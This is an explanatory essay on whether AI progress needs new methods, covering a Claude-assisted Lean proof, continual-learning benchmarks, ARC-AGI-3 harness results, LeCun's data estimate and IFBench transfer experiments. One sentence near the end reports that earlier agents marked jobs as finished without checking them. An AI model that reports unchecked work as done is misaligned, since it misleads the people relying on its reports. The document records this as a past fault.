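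Alpöge and Claude's Riemann proof can't have been recalled, because nobody had written it before. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on his own proof for almost twelve years and had shown it to colleagues, but his draft takes a completely different approach, according to Off the Kuff.

People also get simple questions wrong despite having the relevant knowledge. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. This error doesn't show that they know nothing about the Bible. It resembles o1's mistake because the question looks so familiar that people miss the changed detail.

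In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what a speaker knows about the language, from *performance*, what the speaker actually says, which is affected by tiredness, distraction and limited memory. Someone who loses track partway through a long sentence still knows the grammar. Similarly, a model may fail because it lacks an ability or because something keeps it from using an ability it has.

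The distinction between competence and performance is useful only if a test can tell them apart. Suppose a model succeeds with probability $p_0$ under ordinary wording and $p_1$ under the best known wording that adds no information about the answer. Then $p_1-p_0$ is a failure of performance. The remaining $1-p_1$ may be a lack of competence, although someone could still find a better wording.

For example, Piper gave models the lead-up to a scene from an obscure detective novel and found that they wrote better when told to predict what came next than when told to write it. The word "predict" contains no advice about style, so the models must already have been able to write the better version. Post-training had probably taught them to use a showier style when asked to write. She reports this as an impression, without scores, but others could easily test it.

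The chess result is different, because a list of legal moves does the calculation that Claude Opus was failing at. The improvement shows that the model could choose from a list better than it could make one, not that it had a hidden ability to work out legal moves. Both kinds of help raise the score, and people who want to defend a model tend to count both as proof that the ability was there.

The remedy depends on the kind of failure. Developers can reward a behaviour that the model already produces when a prompt is worded a certain way, but a missing ability needs new training or a tool. A tool for listing legal chess moves is easy to supply, because any chess program can do it.

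The comparison with human slips is limited, though, because other people share the Moses mistake and can anticipate it, and anyone who makes it sees the problem as soon as someone points it out. Users have no similar sense of where a model will slip. A model's failure on a simple task doesn't undo its success on a hard one, but it does show that the success didn't guarantee ability on simpler tasks. Employers routinely assume that someone who can do the hard part of a job can do the easy part, and probably the most important practical consequence of uneven ability is that this assumption isn't safe with a model.

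### Does a great proof leave only know-how?

Alexandr Wang of Meta draws the opposite conclusion, that a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis lacks only know-how. According to Omni's *AI-chefen*, he wrote that many physicists would consider the atomic bomb easy homework by comparison. But building the bomb also took factories, more than 100,000 workers and years of organisation, and a problem's intellectual difficulty is a poor guide to how much of these it requires.

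Claude supplied much of the know-how in the proof, which doesn't fit the view that models have intellect but lack know-how. Over 90% of the original code builds mathematical machinery, much of it new to Lean. Alpöge says his main contribution was choosing the direction. In an office, that would mean deciding which problem to work on and which approach is promising, which is hard to call an implementation detail.

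A defender of Wang's position could answer that models are quickly learning to choose directions too. Keating's first impressions give this some support. He found that OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof mostly combined ideas that people had already toyed with, but the full proof looked completely different to him. If mathematicians find new concepts in it and can trace them to Claude, the case for broad inventiveness will be stronger, but somebody has to understand the proof first. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician known for his work with Lean, as saying in November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

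A clean test would give a model an open problem without Alpöge's involvement and with a published budget. The solution to the original problem is now public, so the experimenters would have to choose a different one before anyone knew whether the model could solve it.

### Can mathematics stand for other work?

Mathematics is unusually easy to check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, its kernel, tests every step against basic logical axioms. Unlike a language model, the kernel doesn't use statistics, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages to guard against bugs. Because the check is so strict, a failed attempt wastes only computing time, which is rarely true of other work.

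The Riemann hypothesis also had an exact statement, which experts had written into Mathlib and vetted before Claude started. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard, quoted by Off the Kuff, warns that people must check that a Lean proof establishes what they want it to. For a famous conjecture, they can do this in a day. But much of the work of writing a good marketing plan is working out what would count as one.

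Even in mathematics, Lean can't score much of the work. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao argues that the profession should value finding proofs less and digesting them more. By digesting, he means explaining a result and finding the right proof rather than the first. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof without fully understanding it. By their standards, Claude and Alpöge had done only part of a mathematician's work by 20 November.

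Some of the rest may be easier to automate than it sounds. Five days later, Anthropic had cut the proof by more than 99%. Lean could confirm that the proof was still valid after each simplification, and anyone could measure the reduction by counting lines. But only readers, not a program, can judge whether the more readable version is clear.

Programming with good tests shares many of these advantages, and so do parts of AI research. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Software can check the budget and the bookings, but it can't check whether two estranged relatives should share a table.

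If practice at mathematics improved general judgment, models that got much better at proofs should also get better at errands without being trained on them. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed FrontierMath's hardest tier and still left errands unfinished, but this is only weak evidence against a general benefit. A firmer answer would require testing models on kinds of work that developers left out of training.

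## Learning what training did not cover

People who think a new method is needed usually accept that models do well at work their training covered. They object that a person can learn a new kind of work long after leaving school, while a model can do so only while the material is in its context. In particular, they say models lack the ability to retain what they learn, to learn from few examples, and to understand how the physical world behaves.

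### Learning that lasts

*Continual learning* means improving through experience after training while keeping older abilities. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, writes it as an update:

$$(\theta_{n+1},\,s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n,\,s_n,\,e_n)$$

Here $\theta_n$ stands for the model's weights, $s_n$ for whatever the harness stores outside them, $e_n$ for new experience, and $U_n$ for the procedure that turns experience into changes. In ordinary use, only $s_n$ changes. The model can use earlier text as long as it stays in the context, the text the model can read at one time. The harness can save notes, and it can also search a store of documents and paste the relevant ones into the context (retrieval).

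A model's weights change only when developers retrain it, which they now do often. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so new public facts can reach the weights within months. But developers can't put one company's private habits into a model that everyone uses, and a separate copy for each customer would need its own training and upkeep.

The obvious alternative is to update the weights a little after every job. The trouble is that all of a network's knowledge shares the same weights, and training on new material lowers the loss on that material only. Nothing stops the update from ruining something else. Researchers have called this *catastrophic forgetting* since 1989. One well-known remedy, from 2017, adds a penalty to the loss:

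$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

$\theta_i^{*}$ is the old value of weight $i$, and $F_i$ estimates how much earlier tasks depend on it. A larger $\lambda$ protects old knowledge better but makes it harder for the model to learn new material. Developers can also train only a small set of added weights, which changes the model less.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught models facts one after another and tested how well they retained each fact after later updates. Models used a new fact better when they had trained on varied examples of it than when they had seen the same sentence repeatedly. Some facts that had disappeared from a model's answers still affected the probabilities it gave to words. Such a fact is still in the model but hard to retrieve, so the problem looks easier to solve than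 the term "catastrophic forgetting" suggests.

Work on updating weights during use is growing quickly. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found 87 papers on it, including some that give a model a periodic "sleep" phase to move recent experience from its context into its weights. A less direct approach leaves the facts in notes and trains the model to use them better. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) finds signs that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can teach this skill. If that holds up, a method that laboratories already use every day would at least partly close one of the gaps that critics cite most often.

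### How much do current systems learn on the job?

A strong model may do well on the fortieth task in a series through general ability alone, without learning from the first thirty-nine. To isolate learning, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) runs every system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once with none, and subtracts the second score from the first.

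They built six series of tasks, on subjects such as disease outbreaks, sales forecasts and radio signals. Each series has a hidden structure that a system can discover only by working through the tasks. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

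If $\bar r_{\text{with}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{without}}$ are the average rewards with and without experience, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, the normalised gain is

$$\hat g=\frac{\bar r_{\text{with}}-\bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

If an agent needs 12 of its 15 queries without experience and 9 with it, its reward rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If the maximum reward is 1, that increase is 25% of the possible gain.

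The best system gained about as much over all six series. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% when its harness kept the whole history in its context, and 18.2% when it had to keep its own notes. ACE, a dedicated memory system that keeps a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost more than any other system, at $62.80 a run. Agents often kept a wrong early belief despite feedback, or gave too much weight to their most recent tasks.

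Current systems do learn on the job, but they miss most of the available improvement. How bad this is depends on how well people would do, and the maximum reward isn't a human score. The models tested also date from before the autumn. Claude Opus 4.7, a larger model than Sonnet 4.6, was also tested and didn't score highest, which is weak evidence that this kind of learning doesn't improve automatically with scale.

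The *Continual Learning Exam*, from October, used newer models. It has 120 tasks of five levels each, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next, where it can use what it learned earlier. The models' weights stayed frozen. Even with feedback and a second try after each failure, the best system, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of levels and passed all five levels in 23.3% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% of levels.

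These numbers are lower than Opus 5's pass rate on the levels it reaches, because each failure also forfeits the levels above it. An agent with a 0.75 probability of passing each level it reached would finish all five levels in $0.75^5$, or 24%, of tasks and pass about 46% of all levels. Opus 5's results are close to these. The score also mixes learning with prior ability, so it measures learning less directly than Asawa and colleagues' subtraction does.

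*Learning on the Job* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. An agent with frozen weights received verdicts on its work, followed by corrections, and stored both. Mistral Large succeeded on its first try 2.6 times as often as with a fixed collection of documents, and the agent solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed. Claude Sonnet 5 also improved. The comparison is easier than the one Asawa and colleagues made, because a fixed collection contains no experience, whereas their memory systems had to beat a complete record. Being told the right answer also helps an agent a great deal.

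### Can a longer context do the job?

Plain context did best in Asawa and colleagues' test, which fits engineers' most common reply. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that continual learning may not be a barrier, because broad pretraining and learning within a long context might cover most of what an employee learns on the job. He regards making contexts longer as an engineering problem.

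A context of one million tokens holds about 750,000 words, which would take a person around 50 hours to read and is a decent introduction to a job. But an agent that reads and writes 500,000 tokens a day fills it in two days, and doubling the length of the text quadruples the work of standard attention, the operation that relates every token to the others. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds that relevant details get lost in a long, unmanaged history, and concludes that current agents can't reliably improve over long deployments. A person or a system then has to choose what to keep, and the note-keeping version of Sonnet 4.6 fell behind at this.

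Some people expect scaling itself to let models learn over longer periods. A precedent is GPT-3, which in 2020 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-2 had done this poorly, and OpenAI had changed little except the scale. Perhaps models that can learn over an hour today will be able to learn over a month after a few more rounds of scaling.

GPT-3 is a weaker precedent than it looks, because pretraining rewarded it for using the start of a document to predict the rest, which gave it plenty of practice at learning within a page. Very few documents record one person learning a job over months. A laboratory could build practice environments of that length, but each attempt would take a long time and produce a single result, an extreme form of the problem Ord raised about reinforcement learning. The conjecture may still be right if the skill of learning over an hour carries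 over to a month, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Learning from few examples

*Sample efficiency* is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Language models start out far less sample-efficient than people. BabyLM, a research competition, gives models 100 million words, roughly what a child may hear by age 12. Chinchilla, already an old model, trained on about ten thousand times as many.

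Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks this points to the central flaw. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models are like the first, only more so. The comparison was meant to explain why models that excel on tests will introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

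The standard reply is that the comparison with a child leaves out evolution, which prepared the child's brain over hundreds of millions of years. Pretraining may do the same for a model. If so, the fair comparison is how much data a trained model needs to learn something new, and it can often learn an invented word or an unfamiliar file format from a single example.

Sutskever anticipated this. He accepts that evolution may explain why people see and walk so well, but people also learn mathematics and programming from modest practice, and neither existed for nearly all of our evolutionary past. He infers that people have a better way of learning in general, not just abilities inherited from evolution. The argument is good, but it leaves open whether this is one method or many small advantages. He declined to say in public what he thinks the missing principle is.

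François Chollet's complaint that training data can buy skill rests on the same idea. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, his measure averages this ratio over many tasks:

$$\frac{\text{difficulty of generalising to the task}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}$$

More training on a task raises a system's score on it, but also raises the denominator, which includes the amount of training. A model that needs a million practice games to play as well as a person who has played ten is as skilled at the game as that person, but much less intelligent by this measure.

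### ARC-AGI

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks to measure how well a system learns what its training did not cover. Each puzzle in the first version, from 2019, gives a few pairs of small coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. The puzzles draw on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so knowledge from books should help little. Language models did badly for five years. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more compute, after OpenAI had trained it on some of the public puzzles.

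Version 2, from 2025, kept the format but made the puzzles resistant to brute force. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, introduced it with the words "Scale is not enough". The winner of that year's contest, which limits compute, scored 24%, and the foundation concluded that AGI still needed new ideas. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

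In ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, an agent plays a game without being told the rules or the goal. At each step it receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It has to find out what the shapes are, what its actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions it takes on each level with a human baseline, so an agent that completes every level by trial and error still does poorly.

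When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored about 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month, as ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with what it calls a provider adapter, on the same set of unpublished games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

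Under the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter uses OpenAI's features for managing context, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the history when it grows long. The weights are the same in both cases.

OpenAI had been making this point since July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same two features had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The Decoder explains that the official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard setup to compare different companies' models on equal terms.

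| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology site about the results the foundation released on 4 December. ARC Prize's own list doesn't label the harness, but its figure for Fable 5.2 is so far above the standard score that it presumably belongs in the last column. Articles that still describe these games as far beyond current models are out of date.

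### Why both sides claim the result

To supporters of the engineering view, this looks like a gap closing just as they predict. The model fell well short with one harness but nearly completed the test with another, with no change to its weights. OpenAI had not built the two features for these games. People remember their reasoning between moves, so the adapter arguably puts the model in a more human position than the standard harness does.

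The result also meets Chollet's challenge on its own terms, at least partly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way even after models could finish the games. Its president, Greg Kamradt, praised how efficiently Astra learns to handle unfamiliar environments in a statement on OpenAI's launch page.

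Sceptics focus on results from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points better than at maximum effort with the standard harness. It adds that press reports had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Under that harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, still a very large gain for a few months. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should solve the games under the standard conditions.

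The standard harness seems to test mainly whether a model can decide what to write down. The four models in the table finish within three points of one another when their reasoning is preserved, but more than 30 points apart when they have to rely on notes. Asawa and colleagues saw the same effect on a smaller scale when Sonnet 4.6 learned less from its own notes than from a full record. The record of a game is short enough to fit in a model's context, but the record of a year at a company isn't, so an agent there would have to rely on the weaker skill, note-taking. Fable 5.2's 81.2% suggests that this skill is improving too.

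A harness can contribute ideas as well as memory. Zeng and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything seen so far and plan inside it. They report 99% on the public games for a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, both older than Astra. Strands Agents, a developer of agent software, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness. ARC Prize has verified neither result, anyone can study the public games in advance, and Zeng and colleagues used a second model to rerun the games that went badly, keeping the better score. They also gave the models the procedure of guessing a rule, testing it and revising it, whereas Astra devised its own shorthand for the games' rules under the standard harness.

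The deeper objection is that the action count measures only experience within the game, while Chollet's denominator also includes experience from training. The Decoder observes that Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's jump and that targeted data and reinforcement learning are plausible causes. If laboratories trained their models on thousands of similar games, the models learned a new game quickly because they had already practised that kind of game at length. This would still be useful transfer, since the scored games were unpublished, but only to games much like the ones used in training. Laboratories don't disclose enough for outsiders to check.

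ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress in generalisation but declines to call the model AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of life. The score also doesn't measure what a model retains after playing. When the harness clears its record, Astra has to discover the same game again.

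The foundation was right that new ideas were needed if reasoning models and better context management count as new ideas, but if they count as tuning, it was wrong within a year. The 2026 contest gives the first reading some support. Four teams passed 85% on version 2 with systems that run offline, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard, well above the previous year's winning score on the private one. For this kind of puzzle, a clever method can evidently replace a great deal of scale. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing an idea rather than applying one.

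### The physical world

A *world model* predicts how a situation will change, including what will follow from an action. People use one to avoid spilling a full cup as they carry it through a doorway. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that a system can't learn a good world model from text.

His best-known argument is a calculation he posted in March 2024. A language model had trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens of two bytes each, or $2\times10^{13}$ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. Each of the two optic nerves has a million fibres, and he put each fibre at 10 bytes a second, so the child has taken in

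$$2\times10^{6}\times 10\times 16{,}000\times 3{,}600\approx 1.2\times10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

This is about 58 times the model's total, and LeCun rounded it to 50. That part of the arithmetic is right. (He also wrote that vision has 16 million times the bandwidth of language, but his own figures of 20 million and 12 bytes a second give 1.7 million.)

LeCun's inputs affect the comparison more than the slip does. In later talks he assumed that each nerve fibre carries one byte a second, which cuts the child's total to $1.2\times10^{14}$ bytes, and that the model trains on $3\times10^{13}$ tokens of three bytes each, or $9\times10^{13}$ bytes. These figures shrink the child's lead from 58-fold to about 1.3-fold, so a child and a large model would have received about the same amount of data. The lower rate for nerve fibres is probably the better one, since neuroscientists who extrapolated from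 guinea pig retinas in 2006 estimated that a human eye sends roughly ten million bits a second, or a little over one byte a second per fibre.

Bytes are a poor measure of learning. A screen of random static carries more bytes than a film of the same length and teaches nothing. Most of what a child sees in any second is what it saw in the second before, and its two eyes see nearly the same scene. LeCun replies that redundancy helps, because a system that learns by predicting needs regularities to find. That is true, but it means the number of bytes doesn't determine how much there is to learn. Children born blind also grow up to speak and reason normally, so the optic nerve's bytes aren't essential. Physical experience may still be necessary, because these children have touch, hearing and their own movements.

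Developers could overcome a shortage of video. LeCun's former group at Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a model released in 2025, on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times the number of hours a four-year-old has been awake. It predicts an abstract summary of what comes next rather than every pixel, as LeCun recommends. After training on another 62 hours of robot data, it could control robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories to pick up and place new objects most of the time. This was impressive, but far short of what a four-year-old can do. The child probably has an advantage because it can act and see what happens, which a model can't do by watching videos. Simulations can give a model many chances to do this, but they are only as realistic as people make them.

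Mainstream language models are now being tested on robot control too. The RoboDojo benchmark tests how well a model controls a simulated two-armed robot. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1, its predecessor from two months earlier. Anthropic says the model controls robots much better even on tasks it was never explicitly trained on. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes the company's claim that the model also beat most AI systems built specifically for robots, and Anthropic employee Alex Albert's remark that robotics "will fall to the bitter lesson too".

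This is evidence against the view that a system built around language can make no progress with physical control. It doesn't prove Albert right, because the robot was simulated, the company reported its own result, and a model "never explicitly trained" on a task may still have practiced similar ones. A language model could also move an arm from camera images without predicting physics in the way LeCun has in mind. Still, the score more than doubled between two releases, which would be surprising if the gap were permanent.

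### The critics disagree about what is missing

LeCun and Sutskever draw opposite conclusions from how children learn. LeCun thinks a child understands the world because it has seen so much. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever said that a five-year-old already recognises cars well enough to drive, despite having seen very little, mostly the inside of its parents' house. Both can be right about how much a child has seen, since LeCun is counting bytes and Sutskever is considering variety. But if Sutskever is right about the cause, training a model on the bytes LeCun asks for would not solve the main problem, and if LeCun is right, applying a better learning rule to text would not help.

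Chollet largely agrees with Sutskever about what is wrong but proposes a more specific solution. He wants systems that assemble a new program for each new problem, using a neural network to guide the search. Zeng and colleagues' harness does something fairly similar with an ordinary language model, so it is hard to say whether Chollet's idea has replaced the engineering approach or become part of it.

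Demis Hassabis is the least committed of the four. He counts lasting learning among the open problems and has said that AGI probably needs "one or two more breakthroughs". In December 2025 he also said that scaled-up versions of current systems will be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it. He runs one of the largest scaling efforts, so quoting only the first remark wrongly makes him sound like an opponent of scaling.

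It would be a mistake to treat the four as independent witnesses to one missing method. But their disagreement doesn't help the engineering view as much as one might think, because the new-method view needs only one of them to be right. Suppose each of the three abilities has a 30% chance of needing a new method. If the three chances are independent, the probability that at least one ability needs a new method is

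$$1-0.7^3\approx 0.66$$

If all three stem from the same underlying problem, it is only 30%. The 30% is an invented figure. A poll such as the AAAI's doesn't help to choose between the two cases, because it shows how many researchers doubt current approaches but not whether they share the same reason.

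## Evidence that would tell the two views apart

Polls of researchers can't settle this dispute, but some experiments could. An observation helps to decide between two views only if one of them gave it a higher probability than the other did. If $E$ is the engineering view, $N$ the new-method view and $D$ the observation, then by Bayes' rule

$$\frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(N\mid D)}=\frac{P(E)}{P(N)}\times\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(D\mid N)}$$

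Suppose somebody gives the two views even odds before an experiment in which a model practises some kinds of instruction and then faces others. She thinks the practice will carry over well with probability 0.7 if the engineering view is right, and 0.2 if the new-method view is right. By "well" she means that the share of failures removed on the new kinds will be at least half the share removed on the practised ones. If that happens, her probability for the engineering view rises to

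$$\frac{0.5\times0.7}{0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0.2}\approx 0.78$$

If it doesn't happen, the probability falls to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.8), or 27%. The likelihoods are invented, but either result of a good test would change her mind.

A new benchmark record is weak evidence for either view, because records are likely under both. If the probability of a record is 0.95 under one view and 0.90 under the other, someone who started at even odds should move only to 51% in favor of the first. Ten records are also weak evidence, since a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on similar ones.

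A single embarrassing error is also weak evidence, because somebody would post one whichever view was right. If a model makes a ridiculous mistake once in a million answers and gives a billion answers a day, users could post a thousand such mistakes every day.

### Six tests

| Test | Engineering view expects | New-method view expects |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh variants of an old failure | About as many failures as on the published version | Many more failures |
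| Failure rate in successive models | A fall towards zero | A floor |
| Tuning on some kinds of instruction | Other kinds improve nearly as much | Other kinds improve little |
| One model with and without a harness | A general harness helps on new tasks too | A harness helps where its writers foresaw the task |
| Cost of each halving of a failure rate | Steady or falling | Steeply rising |
| Real work compared with benchmarks | Real work catches up after a delay | The difference remains |

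The last column applies only to a failure that needs a new method, and people who believe such a failure exists have to name it in advance. Otherwise they could test 20 failures and report whichever one looked permanent. If each had a 5% chance of looking permanent by luck, at least one would do so 64% of the time.

For the first test, an independent group takes a known failure and writes several hundred new versions of it, which it keeps private. People should answer them too, because the new versions may be harder than the original. In a January 2025 list of failures, Marcus cites a finding that OpenAI's o1 did 30% worse on problems from the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, after researchers made minor changes such as renaming variables. Renaming a variable doesn't make a problem harder for a person, so the drop points to a fault in the model.

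Private variants don't stay private for long, because a company can see whatever anyone sends to a model on its servers. The group therefore needs either a new set for every round or an agreement that the company won't train on the questions.

### How many trials it takes

If a model's true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence:

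$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

About 300 trials without a failure put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, and about 3,000 lower that bound to about 0.1%. One failure in the 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The trials also have to differ from one another. If an experimenter runs 30 prompts ten times each, and results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 results contain about as much information as 55 independent trials.

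It takes even longer to tell whether a failure rate has a floor or is just declining slowly. Suppose a model fails 8% of the time. If the rate halves with every generation, it will be 0.5% after four generations. If one percentage point never goes away and only the other seven halve, the rate will be 1.4%. About 500 trials would usually distinguish these. After one generation, however, the two rates would be 4% and 4.5%. Distinguishing them would take about 10,000 trials, so anyone who announces a floor after one or two releases is probably guessing.

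If 1% of a test's answer key is wrong, a perfect model will still seem to fail 1% of the time, so the error rate can appear to stop falling while models are still improving. A laboratory may also have tuned its later models on the failure being tested. To isolate the effect of scale, an experimenter needs models that were trained the same way but differ in size, like the five sizes of Qwen3.5 that Farajidizaji and Raina told to give wrong answers.

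### IFBench as a test of transfer

The third test already exists. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which measures whether practice on some constraints improves performance on others. Most developers had been using IFEval, whose 25 kinds of constraint had become so familiar that many models with only two billion weights scored above 80%. The team wrote 58 new kinds for IFBench, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and attached them to 300 previously unreleased requests from real users. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then leading models, scored below 50% on IFBench.

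The team trained on the 25 kinds of constraint from IFEval and 29 more that they wrote. None of the 29 appears in IFBench. Each prompt contained up to five or six constraints, and a program rewarded the model for each one it satisfied. The table shows the result for Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights that had already been trained on examples and human preferences.

| Constraints | Before | After | Share of failures removed |
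|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, 25 practised kinds | 81.1% | 92.2% | 59% |
| IFBench, 58 unpractised kinds | 25.5% | 44.6% | 26% |

Scores on IFBench rose by more percentage points, but only because there were many more failures to remove. The share of failures that practice removed on new kinds of constraint was 0.44 times the share it removed on practised ones. This is just below the threshold of one half in the example above, and missing that threshold would lower the probability of the engineering view to 27%. But nobody would have been confident enough about the exact threshold to update that much on a near miss, so the fair reading is that part of the skill carried over.

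How much carries over depends heavily on the training recipe. When Pyatkin and colleagues started from base models and had them reason before answering, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 reached about 54% on IFBench, although they scored a little lower than Tülu on IFEval. In another experiment, with about 32,000 prompts, reinforcement learning raised Tülu to 89.7% on IFEval but only to 30.6% on IFBench. These recipes would have looked almost equally good on IFEval alone.

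The gains were uneven too. Tülu's score rose from 7% to 48% on IFBench's constraints about words, but only from 45% to 53% on those about counting. Models could also struggle with a familiar constraint when its numbers were unfamiliar. For example, models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models whose training had covered those limits. Training on a wider range fixed this.

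The training also lowered Tülu's score on AlpacaEval, a general test of answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. When one request asked for the most profitable price for flowers, in at least 972 words with certain keywords and highlighted sections, the model printed the keywords over and over and ignored the question. Adding a reward for answers that people would like brought the AlpacaEval score back to 31.6, but the IFBench score dropped to 30, which erased about three quarters of the gain on new constraints. The team suggests looking for better combinations of rewards.

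IFBench is a fairly easy test of transfer. The same people wrote the training and test constraints, and they chose the training ones to exercise skills such as copying and counting, which IFBench also tests. A program can check every constraint in both sets. Success on IFBench is therefore weak evidence that practice with word limits would help a model to be tactful.

Scores have risen a lot since 2025. Ai2, the research institute behind the benchmark, reported in May 2026 that Grok 4.20 had reached 82.9% and GPT-5.5 75.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 and two smaller Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. Opus 4.7 was level with GPT-5.4 on a general index of ability but trailed it by at least 15 points on this benchmark. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis, the firm that ran the tests, told Ai2 that this skill rarely improves as a by-product of training in coding and tool use. The gap counts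 against the scale-alone claim, since two models of similar general ability should not differ so much. It is compatible with the tuning view, because a laboratory that cares about the skill can evidently improve it.

By late November, the best score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page was 83.3%, from Grok 4.3. That is a gain of 0.4 points in six months, which may mean that scores have levelled off. It may also mean that the autumn's strongest models did not take the test, since the firm's index no longer included IFBench by September, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*. The gain is also well within the sampling error, which with 300 prompts is about four points either way at this level.

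A bigger problem with treating 83% as evidence of transfer is that the 58 constraints and their checking programs have been public since July 2025, so any laboratory could have trained on them. The original experiment tested transfer because the team controlled what the model was trained on. A high score on the public benchmark today may show only that the model was trained on those constraints. Repeating the experiment on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would require new constraints and the developer's cooperation.

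### Harnesses, costs and real work

An experimenter can test a harness by giving one model the same tasks with and without it. The tasks should be written after the harness is finished, because otherwise the harness may contain part of the solution. A restrictive harness can also hide a model's ability, as the standard one for ARC-AGI-3 arguably did.

Tracking how many task-specific rules a harness needs as models improve would also help. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), a column by someone who builds such systems for companies, describes how developers until 2025 wrote rules for each case and used the model for little more than drafting text or extracting data. Models got lost when left alone for ten steps, marked jobs as finished without checking them, and lost track of the middle of long tasks. Developers corrected these faults with rules outside the model. If newer models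 need fewer rules for the same results, they are doing work that people used to do for them.

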